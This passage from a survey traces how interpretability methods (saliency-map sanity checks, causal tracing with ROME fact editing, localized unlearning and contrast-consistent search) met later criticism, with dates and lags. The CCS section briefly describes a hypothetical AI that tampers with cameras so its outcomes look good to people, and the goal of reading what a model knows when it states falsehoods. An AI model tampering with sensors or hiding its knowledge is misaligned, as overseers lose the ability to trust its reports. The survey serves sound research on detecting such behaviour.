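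Nie and colleagues then tested real architectures. Given a photograph of a tabby cat, an untrained VGG-16 (a well-known image classifier) produced a recognisable cat with Guided Backpropagation and noise with the gradient. In a trained network, the convolutional layers filtered out parts of the background. To find out which layers were responsible, they loaded the trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later ones random. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, the result looked nearly the same whether the final layers, which turn visual features into class scores, were trained or random.

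Nie and colleagues also compared maps for different classes over 10,000 images. The gradient maps differed much more from class to class than the Guided Backpropagation maps did, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi had seen little change in either. The two results may be compatible, because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the maps by eye while Nie and colleagues measured pixel-by-pixel distances. Two noisy maps can cover the same object and still differ greatly pixel by pixel.

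### Random weights and shuffled labels

Five months later, in October 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which introduced two tests that can be run on any saliency method. The first randomizes the model's weights. They took a trained Inception v3, a classifier whose five best guesses include the right label for 93.9% of ImageNet test images, and computed a map for a photograph, such as one of a junco, a small bird. They then replaced the weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the map after each step until they had randomized all 17 blocks and nothing the network had learned remained. If the map still looks the same after that, it cannot depend on what the network learned. In a second version of this test, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained.

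The second test randomizes the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, once with the true labels and once with the labels shuffled among the pictures. A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorize them. The networks trained this way reproduced the shuffled labels for over 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains how a picture relates to its label should differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on shuffled labels.

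To compare maps, they used four measures:

- the rank correlation between the pixels' values, with their signs;
- the same correlation after removing the signs;
- SSIM, a standard index of how similar two images look patch by patch;
- the correlation between histograms that record the directions of edges in each map.

As a check on the measures, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four came out close to zero.

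With random weights, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same throughout. For example, on a hand X-ray from a contest on predicting children's ages from their bones, Guided Backpropagation gave nearly indistinguishable maps for a trained network and one with completely random weights.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of randomization. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but dropped to zero almost at once when they were included. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, which explains the outline. For example, if a picture shows a digit on a black background with pixel value 0, every background pixel scores zero whatever the gradient is.

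The outlines in other maps come partly from the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random 3-by-3-pixel filter slid across the image. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. This pattern stays the same from one pixel to the next in a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even the plain gradient traces edges without any training. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures much like those of Guided Backpropagation.

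Some of the verdicts were less clear than a simple pass or fail. Grad-CAM's SSIM scores for Inception v3 were among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed, so its pass depends on the choice of measure. The Guided Backpropagation map changed visibly with shuffled labels, but Adebayo and colleagues counted this as a failure because the map still highlighted most of the digit and would have looked plausible to an analyst. That is a reasonable objection to relying on the map, but it does not establish their claim that some methods are independent of both the model and the data.

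### Tests of the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the first test confuses two reasons why a map might stay the same. In a picture of a digit, the digit is the only object. A good map for a trained network should highlight it, and a good map for a random network might too, since random filters also respond to it. The maps would then agree because both are right. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem.

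They therefore built tasks in which a trained network must attend to something a random network would not single out. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to a picture of a digit, and trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a certain group of classes determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network.

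This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights entirely. Nie and colleagues had already seen that training changes which parts of the image remain in the map. But Yona and Greenfeld judged their maps by eye from examples, and they did not address the shuffled-label test. Guided Backpropagation succeeded on tasks designed to separate the two networks, but it is not dependable on ordinary photographs, where it does not reveal that the final layers are random. Yona and Greenfeld concluded more broadly that the randomization test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

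Binder, Weber and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, posted in 2022 and published at a conference in 2023, went further. Several of them had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that also scores poorly when one randomizes the weights, so theirs is partly a defenders' reply. They showed first that meaningless maps can pass. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

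(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. With both variances equal to 1 and C = 0.01, a covariance of 0.9 gives 0.90, and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Low similarity counts as success in the randomization test, so a method that outputs fresh random noise each time gets a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps resemble noise in many networks, and Binder and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why they did so well.

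They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, so the lake should stay dark in the map even when the upper layers are randomized. In a ResNet, a type of network with connections that skip layers, randomizing one layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so the model had changed less than the test assumes. This defence weakens as the randomization reaches lower layers, and it doesn't cover the X-ray example, in which all the weights were random.

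Their third piece of evidence came from an occlusion test similar to one Samek and colleagues had proposed. They blurred the most highlighted regions step by step and measured how fast the predicted class lost probability. In three architectures, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, so it evidently finds regions that matter to the model. However, blurring the main object damages almost any classifier's prediction, so a method that merely outlines the object could also do well. An edge detector would be a useful comparison, as it was in 2018.

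Hedström and colleagues proposed two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages the maps over many noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the test's bias toward noisy maps. The other replaces the comparison with a measure of how much more complex a method's maps become once all the weights are random. This avoids the problem with SSIM, but it assumes that a good map of an untrained network looks disordered.

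The principle behind the 2018 tests, that a map which does not depend on the model cannot explain it, has survived. Yona and Greenfeld accept it, as do Binder and colleagues, and nobody has revived the use of visual appeal as evidence. The finding about Guided Backpropagation holds in a narrower form. On standard image classifiers, its maps are nearly insensitive to the upper layers and to the class being explained, and Nie and colleagues' theorem explains why. The test has not held up as a way to rank methods. A pass for the gradient or Grad-CAM rules out one defect but is little evidence that the highlighted pixels drove the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues had described their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

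### Practice after 2018, and the lags

Papers on new methods now routinely use the weight-randomization test. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) applied it to every method it compared, and all of them passed, which fits Yona and Greenfeld's worry that the test distinguishes few methods from one another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both 2018 tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists both tests among the standard ways to evaluate a method, and *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports the layer-by-layer version of the weight-randomization test in an appendix.

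The later criticism has had less visible effect. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the layer-by-layer test on its own maps, found low similarity after randomization, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Binder and colleagues' result about noise means that low similarity cannot support that conclusion. Guided Backpropagation also remained in use after failing the 2018 paper's tests. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant of it to explain its classifier's decisions.

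The lags depend on which method and which test one counts:

| Clock stops at | From gradient maps (December 2013) | From Guided Backpropagation (December 2014) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubt, with the swapped neurons (September 2016) | 33 months | 21 months |
| Proof and partly random networks (May 2018) | 53 months | 41 months |
| The two randomization tests (October 2018) | 58 months | 46 months |

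Mahendran and Vedaldi were the first to question Guided Backpropagation, and they did so by testing it directly. Springenberg and colleagues had offered the method as a way to show what activates a given neuron, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the picture hardly changed when they chose a different neuron. The best-known test came 25 months later. The 2018 tests of Grad-CAM came 24 months after that method was introduced. Criticism of the 2018 tests took about as long to appear as the tests themselves had. Yona and Greenfeld published roughly three years after Adebayo and colleagues, and Binder and colleagues published roughly four years after them.

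## Causal tracing and the editing of facts, 2022 to 2023 and after

Attention heatmaps and saliency maps describe a network that runs undisturbed. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, changes activations during the run, which gives better evidence that a component matters. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (February 2022) to find where a model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They then changed the weights at the place tracing identified, and the model gave a new answer. Eleven months later, another group showed that the tracing result for a fact is almost no help in choosing the layer at which to edit it.

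### Three runs of one sentence

The main experiments used GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it should continue with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues ran each such prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, they recorded every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer, which usually made the model lose the answer.
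3. In the restored run, they added the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the activation from the clean run and let the rest of the computation continue.

If P is the probability of the right answer in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run, and 0.38 in a third run that restores one activation. The total effect is 0.90 and the indirect effect of that activation is 0.36, so restoring it recovers 40% of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of indirect effects.

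Over 1,000 factual statements, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Activations just before the prediction had large indirect effects, as expected, since the answer has to be present by then. More surprisingly, activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also had large indirect effects. Restoring one activation at that token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half the total. When Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6.

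They also restored activations while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no such difference. A clean activation in an early layer therefore helps mainly because the middle MLP blocks then process it.

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP blocks take in a vector that identifies the subject and output what the model has memorized about it, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

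### Rewriting one matrix

To connect causal tracing, which studies activations, to claims about where facts are stored in the weights, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. It inserts the false fact that the Space Needle is in Paris as follows.

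The key k is the input that W receives at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over texts with different openings. The value v comes from a search for the output vector that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". ROME then replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, records which keys tend to occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the memory now returns the new value for this subject. The method is named after the added matrix, which has rank one because it is a single column times a single row.

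For any other key, the output changes in proportion to that key's overlap with k. If keys had only two entries, C were the identity matrix, and k were (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) would be unaffected, and one with the key (0.6, 0.8) would receive 60% of the change meant for the Space Needle. Real keys have thousands of entries, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps the change in output for common keys as small as possible.

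ROME worked well when Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that they compiled for the purpose. After each edit to GPT-2 XL, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the original prompt and on paraphrases, and whether the old answer was still more probable for similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected.

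| Method | New answer preferred, original prompt | New answer preferred, paraphrases | Old answer kept, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues also used the edits as evidence about where facts are stored. When they applied ROME at different layers and tokens, it worked best at the last token of the subject, and its effect on paraphrases peaked at layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified. They concluded that they had an accurate understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". Readers could easily infer that they should edit a fact at the location where tracing finds it.

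### Doubts on a forum

The first public doubt came from *But is it really in Rome*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The post says most of its experiments were done "this summer" and discusses MEMIT, ROME's October 2022 successor, as a new paper. This dates the post to between October and December 2022, eight to ten months after the original claim.

Its experiments mostly test what an edit changes. After an edit to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model gave directions to the tower that went past the Colosseum. But when asked to name the famous tower in Rome, it answered "Colosseum", and it still named the Eiffel Tower as the famous tower in Paris. After another edit, the model gave Jeff Bezos's mother tongue as French whenever his name appeared, but gave the mother tongue of "the founder of Amazon" as Spanish. The edit seemed to be tied to the tokens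 of his name more than to the person.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their paper, noting that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement in reverse order require two separate edits. The post includes the caveat that its examples are few and sensitive to wording. It also contains a brief but more far-reaching doubt about where facts are stored. MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers and can make thousands of them without ruining the model, which the post presents as a sign that facts are less local than people had hoped. The post does not test whether tracing picks the right layer.

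### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

In January 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues made that check in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by comparing tracing with editing one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues had compared averages, and found that the layers with the largest average tracing effects were roughly those where edits worked best on average. Such averages can agree even when tracing is wrong about every fact. For example, if tracing pointed to layer 3 for half the facts and layer 9 for the other half, but every edit worked best at layer 6, the average traced layer would also be 6.

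They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that it completed correctly, so that there was a fact to locate. For each fact and layer, they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and computed the indirect effect as a fraction of the total effect (0.40 in the Seattle example). For many facts, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range where ROME and MEMIT edit.

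They then used ROME to edit every fact at nine different layers, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. An edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.95 scores 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score at that layer was −0.13, slightly in the wrong direction.

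Across all nine layers, a regression on the edited layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success. A regression on the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%, and one on both accounted for 94.8%. Uniformly high scores at most layers exaggerate this contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% must come from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little variation for anything else to explain. But the tracing effect also added little for paraphrases, where success varied much more. There the layer alone accounted for 27.9% of the variation, and the layer and the tracing effect together accounted for 30.3%.

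Knowing where a fact is located might be more useful for erasing it than for inserting a false one, so Hase and colleagues tried five versions of the editing problem. They tested four methods on each: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. For each version, the table gives the share of variation explained with and without tracing, using a method for which tracing helped most.

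| Version | Goal, for "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Method | Layer only | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
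| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely although noise corrupts the subject | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Only Fact Forcing showed a clear positive relation, and it was weak. Fact Forcing is also the version most like causal tracing, with the same noise and target, and it has little practical use. Hase and colleagues found that even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose the layer.

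They also checked whether facts are spread so widely that every layer holds a part. In 74 of the 652 cases, the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, but it still did not predict where an edit would work. Results were similar with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL in place of GPT-J, and with a different localization method that sets activations to zero.

### What the test left standing

Hase and colleagues undermined tracing as a guide to editing but did not find an error in the tracing measurements. An indirect effect shows that restoring a particular activation in a particular run is enough to recover some of the answer. Tracing can therefore still help show how information moves through the model, including the role of the MLP blocks at the subject's last token. In its favour, they noted that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. MLP and attention blocks can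 both show large tracing effects, so it took separate editing experiments to show that MLP weights are the better choice to edit. The word "stored" encouraged readers to draw conclusions about weights from results about activations, which tracing alone cannot support.

It is less clear why an edit works at a layer where tracing finds little. Hase and colleagues suggest that the edit overrides the original fact. The layers' contributions add up, so if layers 3 to 8 together push the answer 6 units towards "Spain", an edit at layer 15 that pushes 10 units towards "Sweden" can outweigh them without changing those earlier layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

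This is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers, and both papers cite the same 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues on reordering a transformer's layers. Meng and colleagues cite it for the finding that reordering can change behaviour very little, while Hase and colleagues cite it for the finding that arbitrary reordering does great damage. The damage makes it puzzling that edits succeed at so many layers, and Hase and colleagues left that puzzle to later work.

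If a fact can be overridden from many places, a successful edit at one of them is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. This problem affects many claims beyond causal tracing, because researchers often support a claim about a component by changing the component and observing the expected change in behaviour.

### Edits at random places

Wang and Veitch took up this problem in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (February 2025). They studied truthfulness rather than factual recall, and examined ITI, a method that selects attention heads with linear probes, so they did not test causal tracing itself. The earlier ITI work, which they replicated, trained a probe on each of a model's 1,024 attention heads to tell truthful from untruthful answers. It then added a fixed vector to the outputs of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, which made the model's answers more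 truthful.

Wang and Veitch first repeated this with Alpaca-7B and, as a control, also added vectors to 16 randomly chosen heads. The control had a much smaller effect, and often no noticeable one. Most readers would take that as good evidence that the selected heads are special.

The vectors, however, came from the same activations that had been used to choose the heads, so they may have been badly suited to the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to the same question. With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but in many cases the randomly chosen heads did too. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits were as effective, although none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

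Editing the selected heads was still slightly better at raising the probability the model assigned to the right option in multiple-choice questions. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads may be related to what the model "knows" without controlling what it writes. Their main result is a single counterexample, but one is enough to show that a successful edit at a location does not guarantee that the edited behavior is localized there. Researchers therefore need to compare an edit at a proposed location with edits elsewhere that they have optimized just as carefully.

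### Locating knowledge in order to remove it

The idea that one should find knowledge before changing it also shaped research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge, such as private data, from a trained model without retraining it. Location might matter more here, because an edit that only overrides a fact leaves the original in the weights, where someone could recover it.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (October 2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues found that where a model is edited can matter, but that causal tracing is a poor way to choose the location. They changed facts about athletes and facts from CounterFact in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Restricting the changes to components selected with causal tracing, or with a faster approximation of it, often worked no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes worked worse.

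Guo and colleagues got better results by editing MLP layers that seemed to look up the fact. For facts about athletes, they found these layers by training a probe for the athlete's sport at every layer and choosing the layers where its accuracy rose quickly. After these edits, the old answer was harder to recover with multiple-choice questions or by retraining the model on half of the edited facts. The sets of components they compared had equal numbers of parameters, so the advantage did not come from changing more of the model. They suggest that methods that trace effects on the output tend to select the components that extract a fact and put it into words, so editing those components leaves the fact itself in place.

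Nobody knows for certain which of a model's weights hold its facts about athletes, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, planted knowledge in a known location. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about invented authors. When training on the tenth of the data that they later wanted to remove, they let only a random 10% of the vectors in the MLP blocks' second matrices change. They then tried to remove that knowledge, once by updating those vectors and once by updating a different random 10%.

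Knowing the true location gave no detectable advantage. Across four unlearning methods and both models, the balance between forgetting the target and keeping everything else was about the same for the two sets of vectors, with all p-values above 0.3. In one case, the score was 0.619 at the true location and 0.625 at the wrong one. Lee and colleagues concluded that there may be no single set of weights one has to change. They planted the knowledge artificially, and they caution that the result may not carry over to models that learned it with all their weights.

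In July 2026, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues used a similar design in *LACUNA* and reached a more favourable view of localization. They inserted the personal details of invented people into models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, confining each of six groups to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They scored unlearning methods by the probability that a method's changes single out a weight that holds the target information over one that does not, so chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. Another method tested, AlphaEdit, is a descendant of ROME that edits early and middle layers based on earlier tracing results.

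A simple method that was given the location of the right weights scored 0.915. It removed the addresses as well as the best existing method or slightly better, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. To test whether the addresses were gone, Boglioni and colleagues trained each model briefly on other people's details and then prompted it 200 times. The model that had unlearned at the right location leaked the fewest of the addresses it was meant to forget. For phone numbers and driver's licences, though, the method resisted the attack no better than the best existing one.

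The two studies with planted knowledge conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention right after unlearning, whereas the clearest benefit in *LACUNA* was that the knowledge did not return later, and Guo and colleagues saw an advantage there too. *LACUNA* also favours the right location by design, because it stores knowledge about the people to be forgotten and the people to be remembered in different weights, so changing only the weights for the first group cannot alter those for the second. Its informed method also differs from the others in how it unlearns as well as where. Running that same method at the wrong weights, a control Lee and colleagues used for theirs, would show how much of the benefit comes from the location.

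### The lags

Meng and colleagues introduced the method and made the explicit claim about storage in the same paper, so there is only one starting date.

| Event | Date | Months after February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubt, on LessWrong | October to December 2022 | 8 to 10 |
| First direct test of tracing as a guide to editing (Hase and colleagues) | January 2023 | 11 |
| Tracing compared with another way of locating facts (Guo and colleagues) | October 2024 | 32 |
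| Optimized edits at random heads (Wang and Veitch) | February 2025 | 36 |
| Unlearning at known and at wrong locations (Lee and colleagues) | May 2025 | 39 |
| Localization scored against planted facts (Boglioni and colleagues) | July 2026 | 53 |

The 11-month lag applies to the claim that tracing shows where to edit. The later figures apply to broader or related claims. Other people made some of these after 2022, so the lag for those is shorter than the table suggests. Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them, so at least part of the original team's response came before publication.

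Practice changed slowly. Twenty-one months after Hase and colleagues' test, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), a study of how editing damages a model's other knowledge, ran causal tracing on a two-layer toy transformer, found the larger effect in the first layer, and made its edits there. That may have been a good layer to edit, since Hase and colleagues also recommend early to middle layers. But they recommend them because edits there succeed regardless of the tracing result for the fact being edited, and the way to find such a layer is to try the edit at each one.

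## Contrast-consistent search for what a model knows, 2022 to 2023 and after

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, including their misconceptions. A model may therefore continue a text with a falsehood even when its activations contain the information needed to answer correctly. If researchers could read that information from the activations, they could compare it with the model's answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a more worrying version of the problem, in which a hypothetical system predicts what cameras will show and then picks actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, and the prediction model would contain information about the tampering even though the pictures did not show it.

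A linear probe trained on labelled statements could help show what a model knows, but people supply the labels, so the probe may learn what people believe instead. Questions that nobody can answer have no labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in activation space that obeys the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. Twelve months later, another group proved that features unrelated to truth can obey this rule just as well, and obtained CCS probes that detected whether a text ended in "Banana" or "Shed".

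### Contrast pairs and the loss

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both texts, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each. The two activations should differ both because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues used a step they call normalization, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation.

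A linear probe then converts each normalized activation into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise a loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for a probe that gives 0.5 to both. To answer the question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 here, and any value above 0.5 counts as a yes.

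The loss does not distinguish truth from its opposite, since a probe that gives 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues scored each probe in both directions on the test questions and kept the higher accuracy. Their evaluation therefore used a little information from the labels, and no probe could score below 50%. They described a way to settle the direction without labels but did not use it in their main results.

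### Results and reservations

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They excluded one model from the averages because its training had covered nine of the ten.

| Method | Uses labels in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | No | 62.8% |
| Model's own answers, adjusted to split evenly between the two options | No | 67.2% |
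| Top principal component of the contrast pairs | No | 70.1% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% |

The main result was the four-point gain over the adjusted answers. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points instead of 6.1. A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others, even when the answer words changed from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative", which suggested that it did not rely only on features specific to one dataset.

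Burns and colleagues had less evidence that CCS could find what a model knows when its output is false, which was their larger aim. They put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping that the models would imitate the mistakes. This had little effect on most models. With UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from imitation.

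Burns and colleagues motivated CCS with the idea that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share. But they wrote that in practice CCS "just finds a direction in representation space that attains high accuracy", and said their investigation of whether that direction represents truth was preliminary. They had not tested models that lie, and noted that the method can work only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true.

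Burns (2022), the first author, stated the hopes for the method more fully that month in a forum post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*. He argued that unsupervised methods might one day recover superhuman beliefs from a model's activations. He hypothesized that a future model would represent only a few "truth-like" features, so a little extra information would be enough to pick out the model's own beliefs.

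### Objections in the first eight months

Doubts about that hypothesis appeared before the end of the month. Robert Huben, who posts on LessWrong as Robert_AIZI (2022), summarised the paper favourably in *Article Review* on 22 December, then listed his reservations. Huben argued that language models are good at playing roles, so they might represent hundreds of belief systems, each consistent in the way CCS requires. Huben also pointed out that Burns and colleagues had measured agreement with the right answers, which is the same as agreement with the model's knowledge only if the model knows the right answers.

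Fabien Roger published the first experiments on 13 March 2023 in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Some results favoured CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes, so CCS was finding something the datasets had in common.

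But probes with random weights and no training also did surprisingly well. They averaged 75% on some easy datasets, partly because the scoring reverses any probe that does worse than chance. Roger then trained CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. CCS had therefore found one of many directions that separate right from wrong answers, and the method did not show which, if any, represented the model's beliefs.

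Roger's other results suggested that the probes succeeded for a different reason than the one Burns and colleagues had given. On new questions, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the value for a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4 (0.04 for consistency plus 0.16 for confidence). The probes had overfitted the training pairs and often called both halves of a new pair true, or both false. Their accuracy stayed high because they still tended to give the correct answer the higher probability. On GPT-J's last layer, adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate but did not affect a probe trained with labels.

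One of the paper's authors replied under Roger's post, agreeing with most of it. The author disputed how impressive the random probes were, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four-fifths of the errors. The author also denied that the paper had claimed to find a uniquely good direction, and suggested that 20 directions might be equivalent in practice if they all sort statements the same way. That is reasonable for questions on which the directions agree, but the goal was to use CCS on questions whose answers no one knows. On those questions, two directions that agreed on film reviews could disagree, with no way to choose between them. The author also conceded that the paper's opening histogram showed training data but wasn't labeled that way, and the caption now includes this.

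Two more criticisms followed, both described in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs and owes little to the loss. The evidence was already in the original paper, whose third method came within 1.1 points of CCS without any reference to consistency. That method subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. In mid-2023, Levinstein and Herrmann released *Still no lie detector for language models*, the first of these criticisms to appear as a paper. They found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a method has identified truth.

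Burns and colleagues had also balanced the labels in all their datasets. In August 2023, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) showed that CCS can fail without this balance. The normalization step may be the cause. If the right answer to every training question were "Yes", all the "Yes" texts would be true, and subtracting their average would remove the signal for truth along with the signal for the word "Yes". A user without labels cannot check whether a dataset is balanced.

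### A proof that any feature can satisfy the loss

In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proved that the CCS loss has no special connection to knowledge. Their first theorem starts with any rule h that assigns each question q a 0 or a 1. The rule can depend on anything, such as whether the question contains the letter z. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

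The consistency term is then [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0. The confidence term is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0. The loss is therefore 0, its lowest possible value, and the probe answers each question q with h(q).

Suppose a researcher wants to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and somebody has added "Shed" to the end of half the texts and "Banana" to the end of the others, at random. Both halves of a contrast pair end with the same word. The following probe ignores the review entirely:

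| Word at the end | p(x⁺), text labelled "positive" | p(x⁻), text labelled "negative" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | 0² = 0 | Positive |
| Banana | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | 0² = 0 | Negative |

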